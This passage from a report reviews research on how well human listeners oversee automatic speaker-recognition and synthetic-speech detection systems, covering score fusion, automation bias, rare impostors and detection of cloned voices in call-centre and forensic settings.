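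Other research suggests that software gains more than people do from longer recordings. Bali and colleagues cite a test with clean sentences of less than two seconds, in which the combined answers of many listeners did better than an older system (a Cllr of 0.43 against 0.74, where lower is better). Basu and colleagues cite another test, in which people listened for about 18 seconds on average and their combined answers had an equal error rate of 27%. An older system had an equal error rate of 23% with five seconds of speech and 7% with 20 seconds. This is another reason for a worker to keep the caller talking rather than judge a short clip by ear.

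A listener's language also affects accuracy. The six non-native speakers in the test by Afshan and colleagues had equal error rates of 12.4% when both clips were read, 23.2% when both were conversational and 31.5% when the styles differed. Six people are too few for a precise estimate, but the Spanish-language listeners in the Australian test also did worse than the native English speakers. An organisation that sends voice checks to staff abroad should test those staff in the language of the calls.

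### When listeners recognise an accent

Hughes, Llamas and Kettig (2022), in *Eliciting and evaluating likelihood ratios for speaker recognition by human listeners*, found that software outperformed listeners by a much wider margin. They played 81 British listeners pairs of ten-second clips of young men with a standard southern English accent. One clip in each pair came from a landline call and the other from a studio interview. Each person heard 30 of the 90 pairs. The system had an equal error rate of 4.4%, against 26.7% for the listeners' combined ratings. Individual listeners' rates ranged from 13% to 67%, and the best and worst listeners both said they knew the accent very well.

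Regional accents could give people an advantage over software, because a listener may notice a local vowel that the software treats as a small acoustic difference. Hughes, Llamas and Kettig (2025), in *Human and automatic voice comparison with regionally variable speech samples*, tested this by playing recordings of men from Newcastle, Middlesbrough and southern England to 896 British listeners. Each listener judged eight pairs of recordings, and the researchers combined about 60 people's ratings of each pair.

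| Accent of both speakers | System: equal error rate | System: Cllr | Listeners: equal error rate | Listeners: Cllr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcastle | 13% | 0.71 | 20% | 0.70 |
| Standard southern English | 13% | 0.37 | 20% | 0.77 |
| Middlesbrough | 0% | 0.24 | 33% | 0.84 |

The listeners had their best Cllr on Newcastle voices, where the system had its worst. Even there, they only matched the system's Cllr, and their equal error rate was higher. Each accent had just 15 same-speaker and 15 different-speaker pairs, so one or two recordings could change the ranking.

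The listeners' knowledge of accents was most useful when one speaker came from Newcastle and the other from Middlesbrough, whose accents many British people confuse. When both speakers had strong local features, the listeners and the system each wrongly matched one of 15 pairs. When those features were weak or absent, the listeners wrongly matched five and the system two. The listeners also had some help, because they were told the first speaker's accent.

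A clear difference in accent may be a better reason for an overseer to question a match than a general feeling that two voices differ, because it is specific and a colleague can check it. But the lack of such a difference does not confirm the match, since impostors can share the customer's accent.

### Combining human and machine scores

To find out whether listeners can improve on a system's results, researchers use score fusion, which combines human and machine scores by a formula. A common version is

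$$\ln LR = b_0 + b_1 s_m + b_2 s_h$$

Here *s<sub>m</sub>* is the machine's score and *s<sub>h</sub>* is the human score, both on a logarithmic scale. The researchers choose the weights *b*<sub>0</sub>, *b*<sub>1</sub> and *b*<sub>2</sub> using pairs of recordings whose speakers' identities they know. If people's scores add nothing useful, *b*<sub>2</sub> should be close to zero.

Suppose the system gives a likelihood ratio of 20 in favour of the recordings coming from one speaker, while listeners give a ratio of 4 in favour of two speakers. With *b*<sub>0</sub> = 0, *b*<sub>1</sub> = 0.9 and *b*<sub>2</sub> = 0.5, the combined log likelihood ratio is 0.9 ln 20 − 0.5 ln 4, or about 2.0, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 7. The listeners' doubts weaken the evidence for a match but do not reverse it. An overseer with the final say might have rejected the match.

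The studies found very different benefits. The table gives the Cllr for each method, so lower values are better.

| Test | System | Listeners | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afshan and colleagues, native listeners, both clips read | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Same study, both clips from conversation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Same study, one clip of each kind | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Hughes and colleagues (2022) | 0.26 | 0.76 | Slightly below 0.26 |
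| Hughes and colleagues (2025), all pairs | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Same study, Newcastle against Middlesbrough, strong local features | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.21 |

The large gains in the first three rows are probably overstated. Afshan and colleagues had so little data that they chose the weights and measured the benefit on the same scores, which they warn may have inflated the results. In both British studies, the researchers chose the weights for each pair from comparisons that did not involve its speakers. This is closer to real use, where the speaker is new, and the overall benefit almost disappeared in these studies. The British listeners were also much less accurate than the system, so they had less to contribute.

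Fusion can still help with individual errors. In the 2022 study, the system made four mistakes on the 90 pairs. Each time, the listeners' combined rating was either right or much less confidently wrong, so including it made the mistakes less extreme. A fused score might move some confident errors into a referral band.

Evidence conflicts on whether people and machines make different mistakes. The 2022 study found no correlation between people's and machines' likelihood ratios among same-speaker pairs or among different-speaker pairs. Kudera and colleagues report that people and their system had difficulty with different voices. Afshan and colleagues reach the same conclusion, but their data show considerable overlap. Of the 13 women who were hardest for the system to distinguish, nine were also among the hardest 13 for native listeners, compared with about four expected if difficulty for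 people and for the system were unrelated.

These results don't show what happens when one person oversees a system. The British studies combined the ratings of dozens of people, which removes much of the individual error, and used a formula to produce the final answer. Experiments in which people see the system's answer and then decide are a closer test of oversight.

### Finding good listeners

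An organisation could try to recruit exceptional listeners. In the 2025 accent study, 58 of the 896 listeners had an equal error rate of zero. When the researchers kept only their ratings, fusion reduced Cllr from 0.37 for the system alone to 0.28 on the 104 pairs these listeners had judged. But the researchers had selected them using the same answers that went into this test, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would do on new recordings.

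Some of the 58 were certainly lucky. Each person heard three same-speaker pairs and five different-speaker pairs, and had an equal error rate of zero if all three same-speaker pairs scored higher than the other five. Someone scoring at random would achieve this once in 56 attempts on average, so if all 896 people had guessed, about 16 would have achieved it. People with modest ability would succeed more often.

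The researchers could not find a reliable way to identify good listeners in advance. Neither demographic details nor familiarity with the accents predicted individual performance. They then selected people who had done well in other parts of the experiment, but combining those people's ratings with the system's scores did not produce the same improvement. To choose overseers by ability, an employer would need a much longer test, then a second one with new recordings to check that the best scores were not mostly luck.

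Familiarity with a particular person's voice may matter more than general ability to recognise voices. Hughes, Llamas and Kettig note that people can be relatively good at recognising familiar voices. Afshan and colleagues cite research suggesting that listeners compare a familiar voice with a remembered pattern, but have to compare acoustic features when the voice is unfamiliar. A customer's regular adviser might therefore notice an impostor whom the listeners in these tests would miss.

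The same could be true of a police officer who has listened to a suspect's calls for months. Basu and colleagues infer from their results that forensic software would be more accurate than police officers or interpreters, but they tested only people who did not know the speakers. Before relying on an officer's familiarity with a voice, a police force could test it by mixing other recordings of the suspect with recordings of similar-sounding strangers and asking the officer to pick out the suspect.

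## Experiments in which people see the system's answer

An overseer usually knows what the system has decided before forming an opinion. A call-centre worker sees a match on the screen, and a judge may read an expert's likelihood ratio before hearing the recordings. Seeing the answer first can help, because the system is usually right, but it can also keep people from noticing when it is wrong. Only a few experiments have tested this with voices, so some of the evidence has to come from research on people who review face matches.

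### Listeners with a likelihood ratio on the screen

Courts often let judges and jurors compare voices themselves, even when an expert testifies. In *R v Flynn* (2008), specialists had found the recordings too poor to compare, yet the English Court of Appeal thought the jury should be free to try. Basu and colleagues wanted to know whether such listening adds anything once an expert has supplied a likelihood ratio, so they repeated their test of Australian voices with new listeners who saw the system's answers.

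The group of 57 North Americans with university degrees heard the same 61 pairs of recordings as the earlier listeners. Before starting, they read an explanation of likelihood ratios and saw a graph of the system's results on 999 same-speaker pairs and 87,480 different-speaker pairs recorded under the same conditions. For each pair, the screen showed the system's estimate of how many times more likely the recordings' properties were if one man had spoken than if two had, or the reverse. Listeners then entered their own ratio, which they could base on this figure, what they heard or both.

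Seeing the system's answers helped these listeners, whose Cllr values (lower is better) were substantially better than those of the 61 North Americans who had only listened. But no listener had a better Cllr than the system alone, which had 0.42. The best listener had 0.43, and the best results came from people who always stayed close to the system's figure. In the percentage of correct answers, one listener equalled the system's 87%, another reached 89%, or about one more correct answer in 61 pairs, and the other 55 did worse.

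Any participant could have matched the system's accuracy by copying its answers. The 55 who did worse must have replaced more of its right answers with wrong ones than they corrected errors, so they did not meet the override condition described in the section on arithmetic.

Basu and colleagues do not report separate results for the pairs the system got wrong, of which there were only about eight, so the experiment does not show how many of the system's errors people caught. A listener with 49 right answers, four fewer than the system, might have corrected none of its errors and overturned four of its right answers. Another with the same score might have corrected five errors and overturned nine right answers. The second listener would be far more useful to a bank that loses much more from a false match than from a false non-match.

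The results probably understate how often people follow a system blindly. The researchers included four attention checks, in which a recorded voice told listeners to ignore the system's figure and enter a different number. They excluded anyone who failed a check, so a participant who copied every figure from the screen would not appear in the results. On the ordinary pairs, the software also made people play at least five seconds of each recording, whereas a call centre employee can accept a match without listening.

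The researchers had calibrated the system on recordings like those in the test, so the experiment also gave listeners little chance to notice recordings that the system was not suited to. In real use, a worker who hears a caller whispering has reason to distrust the score, even if they cannot tell whose voice it is.

Basu and colleagues conclude that judges should rely only on a validated system, because adding their own listening would almost certainly make the result less accurate. The evidence supports this for untrained people and recordings like these. Gary Edmond, a legal scholar who worked on the project, adds that other evidence in a trial can influence what a judge hears, and that the judge may then treat that impression as independent support for the same evidence. A system's answer could have this effect too. A judge who reads a likelihood ratio of 100, hears the resemblance she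 now expects and mentally triples the ratio has counted part of the system's evidence twice.

### NIST's tests of people working with machines

More than a decade earlier, NIST had begun to study how experts could use this technology. Its regular evaluations forbid people to listen to the recordings, but in 2010 it added a pilot test in which teams could use listeners, software or both. *Human Assisted Speaker Recognition (HASR) in NIST SRE10* (Greenberg, Martin and colleagues, 2010) describes the test's two versions. The short version had 15 pairs of recordings and received 20 entries from 15 organisations, while the long one had 150 pairs and received eight entries from six. Each pair consisted of an interview and a phone call, and a team had to submit its answer before it could hear the next pair.

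NIST deliberately chose difficult pairs, and those in the short test were hard for both the software and human listeners. An automatic system searched all the available speakers and found 37 pairs of people whom it tended to confuse. The organisers listened to recordings of these people and kept the nine comparisons in which the voices sounded most alike. For the same-speaker pairs, they took the 30 with the lowest scores and kept the six that sounded least alike.

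Teams got 133 of 300 answers wrong in the short test. They missed 46 of 120 same-speaker pairs and wrongly matched 87 of 180 different-speaker pairs. The best entry made two errors and the worst made 11. A team that always answered "different speakers" would have made six errors, and 11 of the 20 entries made more. However, the teams did not know how many pairs of each kind to expect.

The long test is more relevant to oversight. The organisers again used software to find speakers who were easy to confuse, but chose most of the different-speaker recordings at random instead of by ear. The resulting pairs were likely to be hard for software but not necessarily for people. On the 135 pairs that were not in the short test, teams still missed about 35% of same-speaker matches and made false matches in about 41% of different-speaker comparisons. Leading automatic systems did better on the same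 pairs, which is possible because NIST chose the pairs with one system and others need not have the same weaknesses. An organisation might therefore catch more errors by adding a second, different system than by adding a listener.

In *Human Assisted Speaker Recognition in NIST 2010 Speaker Recognition Evaluation*, Martin and Greenberg (2010) found no evidence that human expertise had improved performance. They also warned that the test had little statistical power and did not examine easier pairs. The low power matters most for the short test, which had only 15 pairs. A team that averages 80% correct would get 10 to 14 of them right in nine tests out of ten, so differences of a few errors between teams mean little.

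NIST repeated the exercise in 2012, with sets of 20 and 200 pairs. NIST's web page *Human Assisted Speaker Recognition* (2011, later updated) reports that the second test confirmed how hard it is to combine human expertise with automatic systems. In a presentation also titled *Human Assisted Speaker Recognition*, Greenberg, Martin and Przybocki (2012) concluded that the assumption of human superiority "needs to be qualified". They added that strong results from a machine do not show that it is ready for a particular use.

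### Whether experience helps

In *Speaker verification by inexperienced and experienced listeners vs. speaker verification system*, an extension of the 2010 test, Kahn and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups of listeners. The pair of speakers mattered far more. Between 3% and 90% of listeners correctly heard a difference, depending on the pair. Basu and colleagues report that individual listeners' error rates also varied widely, from 34% to 56%. With so few pairs, a modest benefit from experience could easily have gone unnoticed.

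Forensic experts did better relative to automatic systems. Basu and colleagues cite two teams of practitioners who listened and also analysed pronunciation and acoustics. One team had the same error rate as an automatic system. The other, described by Saeidi and van Leeuwen, had a lower equal error rate than an automatic system.

Schwartz, Campbell and colleagues (2010), in *USSS-MITLL 2010 Human Assisted Speaker Recognition*, explain how the first of these teams worked. An expert from the US Secret Service transcribed each recording, marked features of pronunciation, and gave the pair a score between 0.3 and 0.9 for how similar and distinctive the voices were. The team then combined this with the machine's score:

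$$f = wq + (1-w)s$$

Here *q* is the expert's score, *s* is the machine's score between 0 and 1, and *w* is the weight given to the expert. The team declared a match when *f* was above 0.5. An expert chose *w* separately for each pair, based partly on how well the machine suited the recordings. The expert never set *w* below 0.5 because the team knew that NIST had picked difficult pairs.

This gives an expert much control over the outcome. Suppose the expert's score is 0.7 and the machine's is 0.2. With equal weights, *f* is 0.45 and the team concludes that the speakers are different. If the expert's weight rises to 0.7, *f* is 0.55 and the team declares a match. An expert who sets the weight after seeing both scores can choose the answer, so organisations using such a formula should fix the weight, or a rule for setting it, beforehand.

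Schwartz and colleagues considered their results encouraging but said that the exercise could not support fair conclusions about forensic performance or about how people compare with machines. With only 15 pairs, even an accident could affect the comparison. For example, the team fed one pair into a version of its software the wrong way round, which happened to remove an error. The work was also slow. In eight weeks, the team could complete the 15 pairs but could not apply its standard procedure to the set of 150. At that speed, a bank could use such an expert to investigate a disputed payment but not to check callers.

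Trained listeners may hear differences that software misses. Gonzalez-Rodriguez, Gil and colleagues (2014) argued in *What are we missing with i-vectors?* that i-vectors, an older kind of embedding, leave out features of speech that could improve the decision. Hughes, Harrison and colleagues (2017) found in *Mapping across feature spaces in forensic voice comparison* that auditory analysis could still easily separate the pairs that their best system had misclassified. They suggest that the quality of the sound produced in the larynx may help resolve such cases. To reduce errors overall, an expert would also have to avoid hearing differences between two recordings of the same person.

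### Ten listeners who saw two scores

The 2012 test is a rare one in which we can count how many of a voice system's errors people caught. *BUT HASR'12 Experience*, by Matějka, Glembek and colleagues, lists every answer that ten listeners and their software gave to the 20 pairs. Most of the listeners were engineers from the Czech university that built the system. None of the ten had done forensic work, and none was a native speaker of English, the language of the recordings.

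For each pair, the listeners received the original recordings, cleaned-up versions, measurements of length and noise, and two scores from the automatic system. The system computed one score from the original recordings and the other from recordings that someone had edited to remove silence, interruptions and noise. Listeners could use or ignore the scores, and they answered on a scale from −5 (certainly different speakers) to 5 (certainly the same speaker).

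The system was right on 75% of the pairs with the original recordings and on 70% with the edited ones. Only one listener scored above 75%, and three scored above 70%. The published answers also show how often listeners corrected the system's errors on the edited recordings and how often they replaced its right answers with wrong ones. Some listeners skipped pairs, so the last column gives the system's accuracy on the pairs each listener judged.

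| Listener | System's errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Listener's accuracy | System's accuracy on the same pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 4 of 6 | 0 of 12 | 89% | 67% |
| Second | 2 of 6 | 1 of 14 | 75% | 70% |
| Third | 5 of 6 | 4 of 13 | 74% | 68% |
| Fifth | 4 of 5 | 7 of 13 | 56% | 72% |
| All ten combined | 24 of 52 | 39 of 123 | 62% | 70% |

Together, the listeners corrected 46% of the system's errors and turned 32% of its right answers into wrong ones, counting an answer of 0 ("I do not know") as wrong. They were about 1.5 times as likely to go against the system when it was wrong as when it was right, but they would have needed a ratio of about 2.4 to leave accuracy unchanged. The fifth listener caught as many errors as the most accurate listener but made the results much worse by rejecting more than half of the system's right answers.

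The most accurate listener was a researcher in automatic speaker recognition. He started from the system's scores and considered whether noise or a difference in microphones could have distorted them. If the recordings were badly mismatched, he suspected that the speaker might be the same despite a low score. He then replayed short passages, preferably ones with the same word in both recordings. He therefore judged the score's reliability as well as the voices, which may be a better use of an overseer's time than only listening.

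His success could also have been luck. If each of the ten listeners had a two-thirds chance of judging any pair correctly, the chance that at least one of them would get 16 or more of 18 pairs right would still be more than one in four. Matějka and colleagues warn that the results are not statistically significant.

In one pair, the system wrongly matched two different speakers. Eight of the nine listeners who judged the pair also thought they heard one person, most of them with considerable confidence, and the ninth answered 0. More reviewers of this kind would not have exposed the error.

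The exercise differed from routine work in ways that affect the counts. Listeners knew that NIST had chosen pairs on which automatic systems had failed, which encouraged some to contradict the score when the recordings were badly mismatched. One listener adjusted about three answers after learning what the others thought. Towards the end, the group had to judge two pairs a day, but most of those who described their method still spent several minutes on each pair, far longer than a call-centre worker could.

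### Automation bias and unwarranted distrust

Automation bias leads people to accept a machine's wrong answer or to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and teams as well as individuals. They also found that training and instructions do not prevent it, so the awareness that the EU's AI Act calls for may not be enough.

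People can also trust a machine too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use its forecasts, even when they had seen it outperform a person. Overseers who see a voice system lock out several genuine customers may lose trust in it in the same way, and may then ignore a justified rejection.

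Experiments with faces separate the effect of the machine's answer from people's ability to do the task. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, showed people pairs of faces labelled as the same person or different people. Most labels were right, but people were less accurate when a label was wrong.

In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers to rate the similarity of pairs of faces, some with a label saying whether they matched. A label shifted ratings towards its verdict by a full step on the response scale. It made no difference whether volunteers believed the verdict came from a computer or a person, although they trusted people less. Volunteers distinguished matching from non-matching pairs as well as they did without labels, so they were still examining the faces, but the label changed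 how much resemblance they required before calling two faces the same.

The same mechanism could easily affect voices, because it concerns the standard people apply rather than anything specific to sight. A simple model shows what it would do to an overseer. Suppose that someone's impression of a pair of voices is a signal plus random noise, and that seeing the system's answer moves their standard by *k* standard deviations of that noise in the system's favour. They then correct a share *c* of its errors and spoil a share *w* of its right answers:

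$$c = \Phi(z-k), \qquad w = \Phi(-z-k)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and Φ(*z*) is the person's accuracy without the system. The next table assumes that the person alone is right 70% of the time, the system is right 87% of the time, and their errors are unrelated.

| Pull towards the system (*k*) | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores it) | 70% | 30% | 30% |
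| 0.5 | 51% | 15% | 20% |
| 1 | 32% | 6% | 14% |
| 1.8 | 10% | 1% | 12.6% |
| Unlimited (copies it) | 0% | 0% | 13% |

This person makes the fewest mistakes by deferring to the system almost completely, and even then improves on it by less than half a percentage point. Following the system is therefore a bias only when people rely on it more than the evidence justifies. Relying on it less than the evidence justifies is unwarranted distrust. In the experiment by Basu and colleagues, assisted listeners did better than people who only listened but worse than the system, as the model predicts for people who rely on the system too little.

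Listeners who are more accurate on their own should defer less to the system. Someone who is right 85% of the time alone does best with a pull of about 0.9 toward the system's answer. This corrects 55% of the system's errors, overturns 2.5% of its correct answers and reduces the error rate from 13% to about 8%. The benefit would be smaller if the listener and the system tended to make the same errors.

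Real reviewers do not seem to find the best balance by themselves. In *Simulated automated facial recognition systems as decision-aids in forensic face matching tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2023) ran five experiments in which people saw the decisions of a simulated facial recognition system that was more than 90% accurate. Seeing these decisions made people more accurate than they were alone, but they were still consistently less accurate than the system. Basu and colleagues found the same pattern with voices.

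Carragher and Hancock also tested oversight where it should work best, by making the system fail only on pairs that people normally find easy, with human accuracy above 89%. Participants still often left its errors uncorrected, and they overruled many of its correct decisions. A voice system may make some mistakes that are easy to hear, such as matching two people with clearly different accents. This experiment suggests that an overseer who could hear the difference without the system's answer may still accept the match after seeing it.

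### Deciding before or after seeing the answer

An organisation can reduce automation bias by asking reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the system's answer, then letting them reconsider. Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists who examined X-rays with an AI tool. Those who first recorded a provisional answer were less likely to agree with the AI.

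People who formed their own view before seeing the AI's answer were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, so the procedure protected them from bad advice but also made them resist good advice. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Showing the AI's answer first encourages people to use its advice before they become attached to their own view, but makes it harder for them to notice its errors.

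Whether a reviewer should judge the voices before or after seeing the system's answer depends on the reviewer. Most untrained listeners are much less accurate than a good voice system, so attachment to their own first impressions would probably do more harm than good. A forensic expert who can judge voices about as well as the system has more to lose from seeing its score too early. The test by Matějka and colleagues had only ten listeners, too few to establish which order works better for voices. The two most accurate listeners started from the system's answer, while the third most accurate judged the voices first and seldom changed that judgment.

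Recording the reviewer's first judgment also shows how accurate the reviewer is alone, how often the system's answer changes their mind, and whether those changes are improvements, whichever answer becomes final. If an organisation stores only the final decisions, it cannot tell a reviewer who independently agrees with the system from one who copies it. For disagreements where a wrong decision would have serious consequences, the organisation can use the tiebreaker procedure from the section on arithmetic.

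Call-centre workers may be unable to judge a caller's voice before seeing the system's answer, because they have never heard the customer before and would have to play a stored recording while the caller waits. They could first assess whether the caller's request and recent account activity look suspicious, and the screen could withhold the voice result until they have recorded that assessment. This would prevent the voice result from influencing their assessment, though the effect on fraud is untested.

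### Daily practice and specialised training

In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested whether people who review matches every day resist these errors. Their test involved a system that Australia used to screen passport applications for fraud. Reviewers saw a photograph and a list of similar faces from the system's database, and decided whether any showed the same person. The task resembles reviewing the results of a one-to-many voice search.

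Students made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces and more than 60% of those for children's faces. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students. Specially trained and experienced facial examiners were about 20 percentage points more accurate than either group.

The officers' results suggest that years of reviewing alone do not make someone good at it. People who confirm matches at work seldom find out whether they were right, so they have little chance to learn from their mistakes. The same is true of a bank worker who accepts a caller and never hears about the case again. The examiners' advantage could come from training and mentoring or from employers selecting people with unusual ability, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

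The error rates for faces do not apply to voices. A search of passport photographs produces lists of people who look alike, and they are much harder to compare than random strangers. A long list of similar voices should be harder to review than a list of faces, because the reviewer has to play them one at a time.

### Rare errors

The experiments with voices contained a far higher proportion of different-speaker pairs than an overseer would meet in practice. About half of the pairs in the test by Basu and colleagues were recordings of different speakers, as were nine of the 15 in NIST's short 2010 test. In a bank, nearly all callers are who they claim to be. If one caller in 10,000 were an impostor whom the system had accepted, a worker who took 60 calls a day would get one about every 167 working days.

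People tend to miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare. Papesh and Goldinger (2014), in *Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected*, asked people to compare photographs taken about a year and a half apart on average. People missed a larger share of the mismatches when 10% of the pairs showed two different people than when half did. Letting them correct their answers, rate their certainty or take a second look did not remove the effect.

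An earlier study, *Finding needles in haystacks* (Bindemann, Avetisyan and Blackwell, 2010), found instead that people detected rare mismatches about as well as common ones. The tendency to miss rare mismatches may depend on how difficult the photographs are, but later work suggests that it is common and affects professionals too. In *When experience does not promote expertise* (2021), Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson tested security staff and members of the public in three experiments. All groups missed more false identity documents when these were rare, and neither the length nor the type of professional experience or training made a difference.

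The rarity of impostors could affect voice reviewers in the same way. In the listening tests, people tended to answer "different speakers" too often. Months of hearing genuine callers would probably weaken that tendency, so reviewers would wrongly reject fewer honest customers but accept more impostors. Seeing that the system had reported a match would also make reviewers more likely to accept a voice that sounded slightly wrong.

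An organisation that tests its overseers with equal numbers of genuine callers and impostors will therefore probably overestimate how many impostors they catch at work. Planted impostor calls are more realistic if they are rare, but measuring a worker's performance then takes longer. If one in every 500 calls is a planted impostor, a worker who takes 60 calls a day would receive about 26 in a year. That is enough to distinguish someone who catches half of them from someone who catches nearly all, but not to detect a small decline in vigilance.

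## Experiments with cloned voices

In the earlier experiments, people judged which person was speaking. With a cloned voice, the reviewer has to notice that software produced the speech. A good clone sounds like the customer, so the voice identification system reports a match, and a reviewer listening for a resemblance will hear one too.

An impostor can use text-to-speech software to read typed words aloud in a customer's cloned voice. Voice conversion instead changes the impostor's own speech into the customer's voice during the call, so the impostor can answer questions with natural timing. For their study of spoken tasks, Mittal and colleagues used voice conversion to make each of 100 people sound like each of the other 99, based on a single sentence of the target's speech. A speaker comparison system accepted the imitation in 5,643 of the 9,900 pairings, or 57%.

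### How detection software works

A detector of synthetic speech estimates whether a human voice produced a recording. It needs only that recording, whereas speaker comparison needs two. Developers train the detector on genuine and synthetic speech, so it learns to distinguish those rather than one person from another. It can check a caller who has never enrolled, but it cannot determine whether a genuine voice belongs to the customer, so a bank needs both kinds of software.

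*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes some of the traces that detectors can use. Speech generators may switch to an irregular accent on rare words. They also drift towards an average voice, because training minimises their average error, and so lose details that come from the shape of an individual's vocal tract.

A detector may also learn to identify genuine recordings by their background noise rather than the voice, if the genuine training recordings contain noise and the fakes do not. *Defense Against Synthetic Speech* (2026) recommends making fakes by separating each voice from its background, converting the voice and then restoring the background, so that both kinds of recording have the same background.

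A detector's accuracy depends heavily on which generator made the fake. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) report that their own detector was right 94.5% of the time overall, but only 83.7% on fakes from generators that predict sound piece by piece, much as chatbots predict text. They warn that detectors often do badly on fakes from generators they were not trained on. If a detector missed 16% of clones, and passing it were unrelated to passing the speaker comparison, about 9% of clones like those of Mittal and colleagues would pass both, and the overseer would get no warning from the software.

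### Whether listeners notice a clone

*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, by Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), is the most direct test of what an overseer would hear. They cloned the voices of 220 Americans with a commercial service from ElevenLabs, using two short recordings of each person. They then ran two experiments with 604 members of the public who had no special training.

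In the first experiment, 304 people heard pairs of recordings and said whether the same person was speaking. Nobody told them that some voices might be artificial. The median listener answered "same person" for 100% of pairs in which one real person spoke twice, 83.3% of pairs that combined a real voice with its clone, and 11.1% of pairs of real people who sounded alike. By these figures, listeners are about nine times as likely to answer "same person" for the true speaker as for a similar-sounding stranger, but only 1.2 times as likely as for a clone. A listener who compares a caller with a stored recording therefore has some protection against an ordinary impostor but almost none against a good clone.

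The other 300 people heard one recording at a time and said whether it was real or generated by AI. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, where guessing would have given 50%. About a fifth of them did no better than chance on the clones. The recordings averaged about five seconds and had not passed through a phone line. A phone line might hide some of a clone's flaws.

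People did better with longer recordings and with unscripted speech. In a small follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 56.7% for scripted recordings, 76.7% for unscripted ones and 83.3% for recordings in which the speaker read out a question and then answered it. The follow-up had too few recordings to separate the effect of length from that of spontaneity. Still, Barrington and colleagues suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions, which takes a call-centre worker little effort. They advise against using background noise as a cue. Participants often mentioned it, but it had no significant effect on how well they did.

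Participants in such tests concentrate on the voice, whereas a call-centre worker also has to read the screen and handle the caller's request. In *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) gave 30 people a simple memory task while they listened to real and cloned newsreaders. The task did not generally make them less accurate. Call-centre work is more demanding than this task, so the result shows only that mild distraction may do little harm.

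Knowing the speaker may not help listeners much in detecting a cloned voice. Gohsen and colleagues cite an experiment in which students heard a clone of the voice of a professor they knew and recognised it as a clone only 37% of the time. A customer's regular adviser might notice an impostor with a different voice but still accept a clone of the customer's voice.

For *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) asked 47 native English speakers to mark the parts of 20 recordings that sounded artificial. Five recordings were genuine, five fully synthetic and ten a mixture. Participants left 96.4% of the genuine recordings unmarked, but marked only 8.3% of the fully synthetic speech. This measure understates how well overseers with the same hearing would do, because an overseer who noticed one odd second could question the whole call. The participants' combined marks suggested some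 tampering in all five fully synthetic recordings. Participants also rated synthetic voices lower for qualities such as expressiveness, so they may have sensed a problem they could not locate.

In that experiment, the screen randomly labeled recordings as coming from a verified source half the time. The label had no reliable overall effect on accuracy. However, the participants knew they were looking for fakes, and a worker who sees a match from the bank's own system may be more trusting.

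Sun and colleagues conclude from their review that people cannot reliably detect synthetic speech by listening alone under realistic conditions. They recommend combining people's awareness with automated safeguards where deception could do serious harm.

### Honest callers who sound artificial

Listeners who know about cloning also mistake real people for machines. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 Americans the openings of 16 scam calls, each lasting 10 to 15 seconds. Two men had recorded eight of them, and two commercial AI voices had produced the other eight from the same scripts. The most common answer was "human" for six of the eight AI recordings and "AI" for five of the eight human recordings.

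Participants were right only 37.5% of the time, but the researchers counted "unsure" as a wrong answer. The AI voices were generic rather than clones of particular people, and two human speakers are too few to represent callers in general. The experiment is more useful as evidence of how participants reasoned. They treated "um", pauses and small slips as signs of a human, but the researchers had written the same hesitations into the scripts for both kinds of voice. Participants also distrusted voices that were very clear or monotonous, so an honest customer who speaks flatly or reads from notes could arouse suspicion.

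Müller and Choong found the same problem in a much larger experiment, an online game in which 1,768 people made 35,532 judgments about real recordings and fakes from 138 generators. They identified 71.2% of the fakes but only 64.1% of the real recordings. In a similar game in 2021, the figures were 72.9% and 72.7%. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of real speech. That is plausible, but the two games used different real recordings, which may explain some of the change. The overall detection rate for fakes was stable, but it varied between generators. People detected 61.3% of fakes from commercial services, which are easy for a criminal to obtain, and 75.4% of those from an older type of generator.

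Some real voices sound less real than their own clones, according to *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, although clones did not seem more human than real voices overall. A few honest callers use text-to-speech software because they cannot easily speak for themselves. A detector that flags their speech as artificial is correct, but the bank would be wrong to infer fraud.

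Suppose a call centre has 2,000 callers a day, two of whom use clones that the system accepts. If its workers judged voices as accurately as the listeners in Barrington and colleagues' study, they would catch 1.2 of the clones on average and suspect about 650 honest callers. If a false match costs £500 and a false non-match £20, as earlier sections assumed, rejecting everyone they suspected would prevent about £600 in losses and cause about £13,000 in new ones. Giving each suspect a further check instead would cost about £1,300, even at £2 a check. Workers who rarely met a clone would probably suspect fewer callers than people in an experiment do, but they would also miss more clones. A bank should therefore not ask its staff to judge by ear whether each caller is real. It could ask them to do so only for callers whom a detector has flagged or who make a risky request.

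### Asking callers to perform a task

Software can detect many cloned voices when callers whisper, talk over music or do similar tasks, as an earlier section described. Mittal and colleagues also tested whether people could tell cloned voices from real ones, and whether a machine's classification helped them.

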